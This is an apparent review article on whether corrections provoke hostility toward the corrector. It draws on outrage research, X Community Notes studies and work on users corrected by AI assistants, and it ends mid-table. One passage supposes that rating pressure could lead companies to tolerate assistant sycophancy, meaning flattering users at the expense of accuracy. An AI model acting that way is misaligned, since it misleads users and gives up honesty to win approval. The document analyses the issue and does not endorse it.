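# Do corrections of false claims provoke hostility toward the corrector? What moral-outrage research says about users corrected by AI assistants

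## Who corrects, who is corrected and who gets angry

A correction is a message to people that a claim they have made, shared or seen is false. Fact-checking organisations publish corrections, strangers post them in reply to one another on social media, and AI assistants now give them in private conversations. Researchers disagree about how people react to corrections. One common worry is that people become hostile toward whoever corrects them, and so will become hostile toward an AI assistant that does.

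The worry comes partly from research on social media. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2025) found that replies to misleading posts on X grew angrier once a Community Note, a correction that other users write and rate, appeared beneath the posts. Whether this result applies to AI assistants depends on who was angry and at whom.

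A user who heard on a podcast that people never use 90 percent of their brains asks an assistant for exercises to wake up the idle part. The assistant answers that there is no idle part, and that brain scans show activity throughout the organ, even during sleep. The user might shrug, say thanks, argue back or, understandably, get a little irritated. The user could be irritated with the assistant or with the podcast host, and those are very different results for anyone designing an assistant.

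### The three roles and the directions of anger

The claimant is the person who states or shares the false claim, often sincerely. Most people who repeat the brain myth, for example, believe it. In a private chat, the claimant is the user. The corrector is whoever says the claim is false, whether a stranger, a fact-checker, a Community Note or an AI assistant. A bystander sees the claim and the correction but wrote neither of them. A post on X can have thousands of bystanders, but the conversation about the brain has none.

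With three roles, plus whoever misled the claimant to begin with, anger can run in at least four directions.

| Who is angry | At whom | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Claimant | A reader sees the correction under a post and tells the post's author to stop spreading nonsense |
| Claimant | Corrector | The user calls the assistant arrogant or biased |
| Bystander | Corrector | A fan of the post's author attacks the fact-checker |
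| Claimant | Original source of the falsehood | The user is annoyed with the podcast host |

The same angry words can belong in any of these rows. "What a disgrace", posted under a corrected message, might refer to the message's author or to the people who corrected it. Counting angry words won't distinguish the two unless someone also identifies the target.

A user can hardly blame a podcast host for spreading a myth without first accepting that it is a myth. Anger at the original source is therefore a sign that the correction worked, although a crude measure of the user's mood would record it as a bad reaction.

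### Anger at a broken rule

Psychologists use different theories to explain anger at a claimant and anger at a corrector. The explanation of anger at a claimant starts from norms, which *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) defines as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. A norm violation is conduct, in this case spreading falsehoods, that others regard as breaking such a rule.

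People may not always see a falsehood as an offence. Dr Barnoy and his colleagues argue in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How do we stop people from sharing misinformation?* that the norms for sharing information online are still far from settled. Barnoy interviewed Facebook users who had shared misleading messages, and they often gave the same few excuses and justifications. Most readers would probably think a politician who posts an invented statistic has broken a rule, but few would see more than a mistake when someone asks a chatbot about the unused 90 percent of the brain.

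In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to find moral outrage in tweets. For this purpose, they defined outrage as feelings such as anger, disgust and contempt about a perceived violation of one's own morals, together with a reaction such as blaming someone, holding them responsible or wanting to punish them. This is much narrower than negativity, which also includes sadness and fear. When they ran their outrage detector and a standard detector of negative sentiment on the same 26,000 tweets, the results correlated only weakly (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). So a finding that replies became more negative doesn't show that they expressed more outrage.

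Experiments support including disgust in the definition of moral outrage. In *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust in Moral Outrage and Judgments*, Salerno and Peter-Hagene asked people how angry, disgusted and morally outraged they felt about a sexual assault or about protesters picketing a soldier's funeral. Anger predicted outrage only in people who were also at least moderately disgusted. In a second experiment, which used a mock murder trial, disgust predicted outrage even in people who felt no anger.

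Outrage seems to depend more on the conduct than on the damage. Landmann and Hess (2016), in *What elicits third-party anger?*, gave people a newspaper story about a bank employee who talked an elderly couple into a fund that then collapsed. Readers were angrier when the employee had known about the risk and was earning a premium on the sale. Whether the couple lost their money or got it all back made no significant difference to readers' anger, but it did affect their compassion. By the same logic, a bystander can be furious about a false post that has hurt nobody.

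Some psychologists doubt that moral outrage is common. Batson, Kennedy and colleagues (2007), in *Anger at unfairness*, separate it from personal anger at being harmed oneself and from empathic anger on behalf of someone one cares about. O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues (2010), in *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?*, then varied whether the participant or a stranger lost out on a pleasant experience, and whether the loss was fair. They found personal anger and revenge, not moral outrage, and concluded that other researchers had exaggerated how common and powerful outrage is. They also doubted that measurement alone could tell outrage from personal anger, and argued that this takes an experiment that varies the cause. Studies that detect "moral outrage" in the text of replies therefore have a problem, since some of the people replying may simply resent having been fooled. Landmann and Hess's readers,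 however, had nothing at stake in the bank story, so personal anger is a poor explanation of their anger. The dispute also matters less for the question of who gets blamed, because readers who resent being fooled and readers who object on principle are both angry at the claimant.

### Anger at being told what to think

Anger at a corrector is usually attributed instead to reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom to choose. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews the theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. The theory has four steps. First, people believe they have certain freedoms, including freedoms to act, hold attitudes and feel emotions. Second, something makes one of those freedoms harder to exercise. Third, they respond with a mix of anger and negative thoughts,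 which is stronger the more the freedom matters to them. Finally, they try to regain the freedom, either directly, by doing what the message warned against, or indirectly, for instance by belittling whoever sent it.

That last option should worry a corrector, because a user who can't easily win the argument about the brain can instead restore the lost freedom by calling the assistant biased.

Much of the research that Reynolds-Tylus covers concerns messages about behaviour, such as drinking or flossing, rather than corrections of fact. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* extends the idea of threatened freedom to opinions, since people can feel a threat to their freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, or to avoid committing to any position. In Brehm's theory, though, a message can threaten only a freedom that the person thinks they have. Someone who regards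 the brain question as a plain matter of fact has little freedom to lose. A correction has more potential to provoke reactance if the subject is a vaccine or an election and the claimant regards their view as theirs to choose.

The usual questionnaires show what this anger is directed at. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, viewers rated whether the message "tried to make a decision for me" and whether it made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry. These items cover only the message and its effect on the viewer, so viewers could report this anger even if nobody else had done anything wrong.

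So the two reactions have different causes and call for different remedies. An outraged bystander learns from the correction what the claimant did, gets angry at the claimant, and may want the claimant blamed or punished. A reactant claimant objects to the correction itself and wants room to decide. Gentler wording might calm the claimant but would do little for the bystander.

The kind of anger depends on its cause, and the angry person's role is only a clue to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists correction with criticism, gossip and ostracism as ways of enforcing a norm, so a correction can be a mild punishment, and a claimant may take it as one. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* takes up that possibility with young parents, examining whether a reminder of a norm in an everyday encounter can set off reactance. Correctors can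 also break norms. A fact-checker who publicly mocks a claimant may provoke moral outrage in the full sense, both from the claimant and from bystanders.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

Studies of corrections measure four different things, and people who cite the studies often run them together:

- Anger at the claimant, which researchers usually look for in bystanders' replies.
- Hostility to the corrector, which may show up as insults or as the irritation that people report on a questionnaire.
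- Approval, meaning how well users rate an assistant on respect, trust, satisfaction and willingness to use it again.
- Belief change, meaning whether people hold the false claim less firmly afterwards. If a correction leaves the claimant believing it more firmly than before, researchers call that a backfire effect.

A result on one of these doesn't settle the others, most obviously because they can concern different people. Ten thousand furious replies to a post show the mood of bystanders, but not whether the post's author accepted the correction, ignored it or sent the fact-checker an abusive message.

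How politely a user responds to a correction may not show whether they believe it or will keep using the assistant. The user with the brain question might snap at the assistant but never repeat the myth. Another might thank it and go on believing the myth. A third might say nothing, give the answer a thumbs-down and switch to a rival product the next day. A researcher who counted only insults would miss that third user's reaction.

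According to Reynolds-Tylus, psychologists had no accepted measure of reactance for years, so they inferred it when a message failed to persuade people or pushed them the other way. But messages fail for many reasons. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists reluctance to change and concern about deception as motives separate from any threat to freedom. Anger isn't reliable evidence of reactance either, since people can get angry at a message over something as trivial as its grammar or font. Researchers therefore now recommend measuring the felt threat to freedom separately, before the anger and the negative thoughts.

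Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) found in *Polite But Boring?* that polite feedback from chatbots made people less angry than blunt feedback and persuaded them better, but also left them bored. A designer who looked only at anger would have missed this drawback.

### Flagging and refuting

Corrections also differ in how much argument they contain. Some only flag a claim as false or doubtful, while others refute it by saying that it is false and giving the evidence. The Communication Initiative makes a similar distinction in its summary of a toolbox of remedies for online misinformation. Warning labels prompt users to think twice before accepting or sharing content, while refutation strategies target what people believe. A remedy can do both. For example, a Community Note sits under a post like a label but also contains a short text with context or corrections. An assistant can say only that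 the 90 percent figure is doubtful, or go on to explain what brain scans show.

The difference matters for anger, though the theories do not make clear which form should provoke more of it. A bare flag can be enough to show bystanders that somebody has broken a rule, without giving the claimant a reason to change their mind. A refutation gives reasons, but it is also a more obvious attempt to persuade, and according to reactance theory, every attempt to persuade threatens freedom to some degree.

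### Four views to test

The social media findings best fit the view that debunking makes people angry at whoever made the false claim. On this view, bystanders learn from the correction that someone has spread a falsehood, treat this as a norm violation, and direct little of their anger at the corrector.

A rival view, that people turn on whoever corrects them, fits reactance theory and everyday caution about correcting others, but fear of a hostile response is weak evidence that people would respond that way. *User Correction of Misinformation on Social Media*, by Gurgun, Arden-Close and colleagues, notes that people often avoid correcting others because they fear the consequences. The same paper studies how far people misjudge the norms around correcting others.

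Others expect an AI corrector to avoid the hostility that a human would face, because an assistant is not a rival trying to impress an audience, and nobody else sees the user lose the argument in a private chat.

The remaining view is that users stay civil instead of getting angry, but rate the assistant lower, trust it less or stop using it. If so, a company that trains its assistant to earn high ratings has a reason to tolerate sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

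Some of these views can be true together. Bystanders could attack claimants on X while users privately give lower ratings to assistants that correct them, and users could stop using an assistant without ever insulting it. The views conflict directly over whether claimants turn on anyone who corrects them, including an AI assistant, or whether an AI assistant escapes that hostility.

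## Anger at the author of a false post after a Community Note

The main evidence that a correction turns bystanders against the claimant comes from Chuai, Sergeeva, Lenzini and Pröllochs, who found that replies to misleading posts on X became angrier after a Community Note appeared. They collected 2,225,260 direct replies to 1,841 posts that had received a note, or about 1,200 replies per post. Most people's posts get far fewer, so the findings concern claimants with an audience.

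### How a note reaches the public

X launched Community Notes in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch. To join, contributors need six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and no record of breaking its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), a review of the system. A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a note with the missing context, and other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

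A simple majority isn't enough. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The algorithm has to work out those points of view for itself, from the pattern of everyone's ratings. The online explainer *Community Notes by X* goes through the model, which in simplified form predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

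Suppose raters with a viewpoint of +1 like a note about a senator and raters with a viewpoint of −1 dislike it. The last term can account for that pattern by itself, so the note's helpfulness score stays low no matter how many +1 raters like it. If both camps like the note, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the model raises the helpfulness score. X displays the note once that score reaches about 0.4. The model attributes as much of the pattern as it can to viewpoint, which makes it harder for one camp to get a note displayed on its own.

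*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible statuses for a note. It can need more ratings, or raters with opposing views can find it helpful or not helpful. Ordinary readers see a note under the post only if it is rated helpful, so someone who opens the post a minute before the note reaches that status misses the correction that someone opening it a minute later sees.

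ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its helpful Community Note. It also found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often never appeared.

The outrage study predates AI-written Community Notes, so its findings concern anger after corrections from human volunteers. X began letting AI accounts write notes in late 2025, and R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 such notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4 percent of the total. Human contributors still rate the notes, and they approved 18 percent of those written by AI, more than double the rate for notes by humans. Meta now runs a system similar to Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

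### Comparing replies just before and just after

The researchers compared replies to the same posts before and after the note appeared, using a method called regression discontinuity in time. Comparing posts that had notes with posts that didn't would have been unreliable, because the two kinds of post differ in too many ways.

If someone posts a false claim at nine in the morning and the note appears at midnight, the replies may have been getting nastier all day anyway, as threads tend to. The researchers therefore fit one trend line to the replies before midnight and another to the replies after it, then measure the gap between the lines at midnight. A slow drift in mood shows up in the slopes of the lines, so they treat the gap as a sudden change and attribute it to the note.

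The main analysis used a 16-hour window around the display of the note and covered 1,339 of the posts. The regression included control variables to account for other differences between replies. The approach assumes that nothing else affecting people's mood changed abruptly when the note appeared, and no regression can check this completely.

The researchers used a software classifier to estimate the probability that each of the two million replies expressed anger, and the probability that it expressed disgust. They multiplied the two to get a score for moral outrage. A reply that scores 0.8 for anger and 0.1 for disgust gets 0.08 for outrage, while a reply that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. Multiplying fits Salerno and Peter-Hagene's evidence that anger without disgust doesn't predict outrage.

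A classifier's score estimates the probability that a text expresses anger, not how intense that anger is. A mildly but unmistakably angry complaint could therefore score as high as extreme verbal abuse.

### How large the rise was

After a note appeared, negativity in the replies rose by 7.3 percent, anger by 13.2 percent, disgust by 4.7 percent and moral outrage by 16.0 percent.

These are relative increases, and the absolute change is small. The average anger score was 0.154 before the note, and the regression estimates 0.174 afterwards, an increase of 0.020, or about 13 percent (the published 13.2 comes from less rounded figures). If every reply were either plainly angry or plainly calm, that would mean 174 angry replies in a thousand instead of 154, a difference the post's author would have trouble noticing while scrolling through them.

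The increase in outrage is even smaller in absolute terms. A rise of 16 percent corresponds to only about 0.003 on the scale from 0 to 1, which implies a starting level of about 0.019. The number is so small partly because it comes from multiplying two small probabilities. The absolute increase is therefore a poor guide to how outraged people were, but so is the 16 percent figure that people quote.

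The rise in outrage isn't really a separate finding from the rises in anger and disgust, because outrage is the product of the two. Anger rose by 13.2 percent and disgust by 4.7 percent, so the product of their averages rose by about 18.5 percent. The average of many products can differ from the product of two averages, but the rise in outrage of around 16 percent is roughly what these increases would produce, and most of it comes from anger.

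The result is best described as a small and fairly specific shift in the tone of the replies. Anger grew nearly three times as much as disgust in relative terms, which would be odd if they had become more negative overall.

### Whom the angry replies attacked

These figures would look the same if people had been angry at those who wrote the notes, so the researchers checked the target of the anger. They read the most outraged reply to each of 100 posts, and all 100 replies attacked the post or its author. They also searched the replies that came after the notes, and only 0.6 percent mentioned a note.

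All 100 replies were aimed at the post's author, but the researchers had picked the replies that the classifier scored highest for outrage. If they had sampled angry replies at random, we could conclude that at most about 3 percent of all angry replies had another target. The selection matters because resentment of a fact-checker may well be expressed more calmly than anger at someone who lied. A reply like "funny how these notes only ever go after one side" is hostile to the corrector but would not rank among the most outraged.

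The hand-reading shows whom the angriest repliers attacked, but the study's claim is about the increase in anger after the note. The angriest replies under a misleading post were probably aimed at its author before the note appeared too. A better test would compare the targets of randomly chosen angry replies from before and after the note.

The keyword search covers more replies, but it was narrow and would miss people who attacked the correction without using the expected words, such as those who complained about censors or paid fact-checkers. It would also count many people who weren't hostile to the note, such as a reader who taunted the author for getting one. The true share of replies attacking the corrector could therefore be above or below 0.6 percent.

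The 0.6 percent of replies that mention notes could not have produced the whole increase in anger. Even if all of them had gone from a score of 0 to a score of 1, the average would have risen by 0.006, less than a third of the 0.020 that the researchers found. Those replies could in theory have produced the whole increase in outrage, which was 0.003, if they had scored 0.5 above the rest. That is very unlikely, because a reply would need about 0.7 on both anger and disgust to score that high, and many of the replies that mention notes will be jokes or thanks. Still, it makes the anger result more certain than the outrage result in the paper's title.

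The layout of X may also help explain why the anger is directed at the post's author. The study covers direct replies to a post, which are addressed to its author by default. Contributors write notes under aliases, and notes have no reply threads of their own, so the post's author is the obvious target for an angry reader. People who want to complain about the note might do so in a separate post, which the study wouldn't include.

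I would not take any of this to overturn the main conclusion.

If many people in the crowd had become hostile to the note-writers, even an imperfect search would probably have found more evidence of it than these checks did. The checks don't rule out a minority of bystanders who resented the correction.

### Whether the note caused the anger

The most awkward alternative explanation is that different people replied after the note and nobody became angrier. Notes reduce engagement with a post. An earlier version of the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a drop of nearly 50 percent in reposts and over 30 percent in replies and quotes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) also examines replies, alongside views, likes and reposts, and its title indicates that engagement generally falls.

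Suppose a thread would have drawn 1,000 replies, 154 of them angry. If the note leads 115 of the people who would have replied calmly not to reply, the angry share rises from 15.4 percent to 17.4 percent (154 of 885). That would account for the whole rise in anger without anyone becoming angrier. The people who drop out might be fans who would have written "so true" but now feel a bit silly.

The method deals well with slow changes in the crowd, such as the author's followers replying early and strangers arriving later. It can't account for a change in the crowd that the note itself causes, because that happens at the same time as the change the researchers want to measure. Control variables help only to the extent that they capture the differences between people who leave and people who stay.

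A note could make readers angry at the author, or friendly readers could merely stop replying. The replies are angrier on average either way, so the distinction may not matter much to the author. But the finding supports the norm-violation account only if the note makes readers angry at the author.

Because notes reduce the number of replies, the total anger directed at the author may fall even though the average reply gets angrier. If replies fall by 30 percent and the average anger score rises by 13 percent, the author receives about a fifth less anger overall than without the note. This is only a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different samples.

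The timing of notes could also bias the result. A note appears once it has enough ratings, and ratings may come in faster when something else happens, such as a newspaper exposing the claim or a famous account mocking it. The same event could anger the people replying. But it would produce a gap in the average only if it coincided closely with the note on many posts, and with a typical delay of 15 hours or more, there is no obvious reason why it would.

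Classifiers also misread sarcasm. They may score "Brilliant work, professor" under a false post about vaccines as cheerful. If these errors are equally common before and after the note, they add noise to the result but don't create an increase. If notes encourage mockery, which seems likely, classifiers would miss some of the new hostility, and the true increase would be larger than measured.

Each post serves as its own baseline, so the choice of posts doesn't bias the comparison, but it does limit how far the result extends. Every note in the study had already won approval from raters who usually disagree. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes on more misleading posts tended to be more helpful and less polarising, while notes on political posts tended to be less helpful and more polarising. Notes on verified accounts with many followers were also more polarising. The system therefore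 tends to filter out divisive corrections, which are the ones most likely to make bystanders angry at the corrector. A corrector who didn't need prior approval might provoke more anger.

### A second look at outrage in 2026

The closest thing to a replication is a 2026 paper by Chuai and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same four researchers. They collected 418,451 replies from the six hours before and after an author's first displayed note, kept the English ones, and used a language model to pick out 45,593 that discussed whether something was true or misleading. They scored these for outrage with the detector that Brady and colleagues built, so the result doesn't depend on multiplying anger by disgust.

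Average outrage rose again, from 0.306 before the note to 0.364 after it. This 19 percent increase is close to the earlier 16 percent, although the two figures come from different scales and different kinds of reply. The result is some evidence that the original finding wasn't an artifact of one classifier.

The new comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the old one. It only compares the average before the note with the average after it, without trend lines. The posts also differ, since the earlier replies come from 6,887 posts and the later ones from only 2,898. Posts whose accuracy people still argue about after a note appears may have been more infuriating to begin with.

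The average also doesn't show whether the anger was directed at the person who posted or at the Community Note. The language model was told to select replies about the accuracy of either the post or the note, so the average includes both replies that call the post a lie and replies that call the note a lie.

### What the corrected authors did

Anger from bystanders might chasten an author or make the author lash out. The 2026 paper mainly examined what corrected users posted afterwards. Chuai and colleagues followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and four weeks after a correction, and compared them with similar cases in which contributors had proposed a note but X never displayed it.

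On average, authors wrote about as many original posts after a first correction as before it. The estimated change was −0.1 percent, with a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points. The researchers found no significant change in how many toxic, negative or misleading posts the authors wrote. Authors whose critics had grown more outraged behaved no differently from the rest, although the researchers call that comparison exploratory.

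The exception was the quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material before being corrected. They wrote 10.2 percent more posts afterward. They also seem to have written 8.3 percent more misleading posts, but that result isn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The clearest growth was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic, so the reaction didn't show up as open rage.

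Anger might have shown up in replies and reposts, where an author would be most likely to quarrel with critics, but the analysis leaves these out. An earlier field experiment on Twitter found more toxic reposts among users whom a stranger had corrected. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an author had noticed the note, accepted it or resented it. Notes do make authors more likely to delete the post, but this could reflect embarrassment, agreement or prudence.

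According to the 2025 version of the review, a note doesn't meaningfully reduce an author's follower count, and small accounts often gain followers after receiving one. The people who write angry replies are evidently not the same people who follow the author, or at least the two groups are not acting on the same feelings.

Some authors fight back against notes in ways that a study of replies would miss. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which had posted an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note on the post was rated helpful in about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its helpful status. The Tow Center, a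 journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and one other.

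## Whether a finding about crowds applies to a private conversation

The replies that grew angrier after a Community Note came from people with an audience, whereas a user whose assistant refutes the brain myth is talking in private. How much this difference matters depends on why people express outrage, and much of the research suggests they do it partly for whoever is watching.

### What people gain by showing outrage

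Punishing someone who hasn't harmed you seems to leave you worse off, since it takes effort and invites retaliation. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, propose that punishers make up for this by gaining a reputation for being trustworthy. If you see me punish selfishness, you have some reason to think I won't be selfish to you.

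In their model, an onlooker has to decide whether to take a stranger as a partner. Suppose the expected loss from a random partner is twice the expected gain, so the onlooker should refuse. Suppose also that trustworthy people are four times as likely as exploiters to find it easy to punish others, perhaps because they have more allies to protect them, and that only people who find it easy do it. Seeing the stranger punish someone then multiplies the odds that the stranger is trustworthy by four. The expected gain is now twice the expected loss, so the onlooker should accept. Punishing can't win anyone a partner if there is no onlooker to see it.

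Jordan's team tested this in an online game with 397 pairs of players. One player could pay to punish a stranger who had selfishly kept money from somebody else. The other player saw what the first had done and chose how much money to entrust to them. Punishers were entrusted with 16 percentage points more than non-punishers, and they were more trustworthy, returning 8 points more. In another version, the first player also had a chance to share money. There, 30 percent punished, compared with 41 percent in the original version, and punishers' advantage in trust was only 4 points, while players who shared had an advantage of 37 points.

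The model fits social media only loosely, because posting an angry reply is a much smaller sacrifice than paying a fine out of one's own pocket. Some field evidence is still consistent with it. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that, in online firestorms, named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones. This makes sense if people want credit for their outrage, but would be odd if they were aggressive only when they could hide.

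Platforms also reward outrage with likes. Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. When a user got twice the usual likes and shares for expressing outrage, their expected outrage on their next day of tweeting was 2 to 3 percent higher. This effect is small and correlational. To test for cause, the researchers ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 people. Participants scrolled through a dozen tweets from their supposed new network, then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one.

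In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants learned to pick them more often, even when the feed they had scrolled through was entirely neutral. The feed also affected what people chose on their first turn, before they had received any likes. Those who had seen mostly outraged tweets chose an outraged one at odds of about five to one. Because the researchers gave everyone an incentive to collect likes, the experiment is better evidence that people can learn what a network rewards than that they badly want the reward. It also measured what people posted, which may differ from what they felt.

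Observers tend to overestimate how outraged people are when they tweet about politics. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady's team asked people who had just tweeted about American politics how outraged they were, and got their answers within 15 minutes of the tweet, according to *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023). Other people then judged the same tweets. Across the field studies, which included 333 tweet authors and 650 observers according to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023), the observers saw more outrage than the tweet authors reported, but did not overestimate their happiness. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found duplicated observations in three of the studies, fixed them and got the same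 results. Anyone who judges corrected people by scrolling through angry threads has probably overestimated their anger.

Expressing outrage can also make observers think less of the people who express it. In six experiments with 3,377 people, Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed participants offensive posts with either one or two critical comments or many (Stanford News, *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying*, 2018). Participants admired a lone critic, but they thought less of the same critic and felt sorrier for the offender once many others had joined in. The effect was modest, about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale according to Discover Magazine, but it held even for an offender with ties to white supremacists.

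### From the crowd to the assistant

People who expect users to turn on a truthful assistant, and cite the Community Notes study for it, are reasoning roughly like this:

1. When someone debunks a false claim on X, the replies get angrier.
2. An assistant that refutes a user's claim is debunking a false claim.
3. So the user will get angrier, and will take it out on the assistant.

The target of the anger in the conclusion appears in neither premise. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a private chat shares whatever produced the anger on X. At least five features of the X setting could have contributed to that anger, and most of them are missing from a private chat about the user's own claim.

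In Chuai and colleagues' study of X, the people who got angrier were bystanders. A private chat has no bystanders, so the study's figures don't measure how a user feels when reading a chatbot's answer.

People on X directed their anger at the person who made the false claim. If the same happened in a private conversation with an AI assistant, users would get angry at themselves. Some may, but most people would call that feeling embarrassment.

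On X, other users could see a good put-down and reward it. Nobody else sees what a user types to an assistant, so scolding it earns neither trust nor likes. The lack of an audience should reduce displays of outrage more than the feeling itself. Landmann and Hess's readers were angry at the bank employee even without an audience. Habits may also persist without one, so a user who has learned to be scathing on X could be scathing in a chat.

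Bystanders on X could also see the falsehood as wrongdoing. Chuai and colleagues' results fit this, since anger rose more for political posts, where a false claim looks more like manipulation and less like a mistake. However, political readers may just be quicker to anger or more eager to attack the other side. A user who asks for exercises to wake up the brain has done nothing wrong. Asking for help with a leaflet that says a vaccine causes infertility is closer to wrongdoing, but even then the user probably believes the claim and sees no offence in it.

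Finally, angry people on X could direct their anger at someone other than the corrector. In a private chat, every message the user sends goes to the assistant, even if the user is angry with the podcast host.

The argument therefore fails for ordinary private chats. Its conclusion could still be true for other reasons, since people can feel reactance without onlookers or wrongdoing.

### When a correction sounds like an accusation

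A better argument for applying the finding to private conversations starts from the finding itself. If the public regards spreading falsehoods as wrong, then telling a user that their claim about brains is false also implies that they have done something people condemn. A user who repeated the myth in good faith may feel unfairly accused, and an unfair accusation is itself a norm violation. The norm that makes bystanders angry at people who spread falsehoods would then also make those people angry at whoever corrects them.

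Users seem most likely to feel accused by a correction if they have already vouched for the claim. A teacher who has told pupils for ten years that 90 percent of the brain sits idle has more reason to feel accused than someone who heard it this morning. *Polite But Boring?*, a study in which a chatbot challenged people about their choices, offers some hints of this reaction. Cox and colleagues report that some participants felt guilty, which made them uncomfortable without making them reflect. One was "startled" by the chatbot's "aggression", and others asked why it was disobeying them. But a comment on someone's choices is much closer to a reproach than a fact about brain scans is, and part of the complaint was about the chatbot's tone.

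Workplace research gives some further support. Badly handled negative feedback can lead to anger, defensiveness and conflict, according to the literature review in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*. But an employee, unlike a user corrected by an AI assistant, has a job and a relationship with a manager to worry about.

The first reason to doubt that the finding applies is that users usually come to an assistant for information, whereas people who post on X don't ask for a Community Note. A user who types "is it true that we only use 10 percent of our brains?" has invited the correction, so it would be strange to resent it as an accusation. Users who build the myth into a request, such as the one asking for exercises, have invited correction less clearly and may be more surprised by it.

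An accusation also hurts less if nobody overhears it and the accuser has no opinion of you. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* offers a similar hypothesis, that criticism from a boss shames employees more than criticism from an AI. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people reacted less negatively to an unfavorable decision if an AI had made it, because they thought the AI was fairer. That advantage would presumably disappear for a user who already thinks the assistant is biased.

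The accusation argument seems right about a minority of corrections, mainly those where the user has spread the claim or cares about it morally. It gives little reason to expect anger from someone who merely believes a myth.

### Outrage at machines

Users can feel wronged by an assistant only if they regard it, or the company behind it, as capable of wrongdoing. People report outrage at the actions of machines, though often less than at the same actions by people.

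*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies on sexism in hiring. In the main test, 770 people read about a technology company where women were rated lower than men in the first screening. Half read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and the rest read that a self-learning algorithm did. Outrage averaged 73.4 out of 100 for the human and 61.1 for the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

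The gap wasn't significant in the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after a result narrowly misses significance makes a false positive more likely, but five further studies also found the gap, so it is probably real. It was wider among Norwegian technology workers who said they knew a lot about AI, which makes it hard to attribute to ignorance about AI.

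An average of 61 is still a lot of outrage, but participants could have been thinking of the managers who installed the algorithm. The researchers suspected that people might not consider an algorithm a fit target for outrage, so they asked about its "discriminatory actions" instead.

In another of the studies, participants' outrage depended on who made the algorithm. On a seven-point scale, they rated their outrage at 4.96 on average when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women well and 5.83 when they worked for one known for sexism, almost the same as for a human offender (5.85). For corrections, this suggests that a user who believes an AI company has a political agenda could be as outraged by its assistant as by a journalist they consider biased.

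A humanlike manner may matter less. When Bigman and colleagues described the algorithm as having tastes and opinions, people saw more prejudice in it but were no more outraged. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more. The two results are compatible, because people can blame something without being outraged at it.

Some of the outrage was about using an algorithm at all, rather than about what it decided. In a further study, before participants learned of any discrimination, their outrage at the company averaged 23.6 if it screened applicants with an algorithm and 11.4 if it used a person. One explanation, from *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), is that people feel dehumanised when a machine with no understanding of fairness makes decisions about their lives. A user could likewise object to an AI judging what is true, even if its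 answer is accurate.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people react more harshly to an AI than to a human. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, people reported more anger at an AI driver than at a human one. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) is more relevant to language models because it includes an experiment on a chatbot assistant that behaved immorally. Participants judged the chatbot more harshly than a human assistant, but a second experiment with a different scenario reversed the result for the individual AI. One AI's bad behaviour also lowered people's opinion of AIs as a group. If corrections did offend people, the resentment might spread to assistants that had never corrected them.

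In all of these experiments the machine did something harmful or morally contested, whereas an assistant that correctly says no part of the brain is idle has done neither. A user would be outraged at it only if they thought the correction was false, slanted or none of the assistant's business.

### Predictions for four settings

Assistants also correct people in places that resemble X more than a private chat does. The table shows to what extent each place has the five features of the X setting.

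| Feature of the X setting | Private chat, user's own claim | Private chat, someone else's post | Group chat with an assistant | Public thread where someone tags an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
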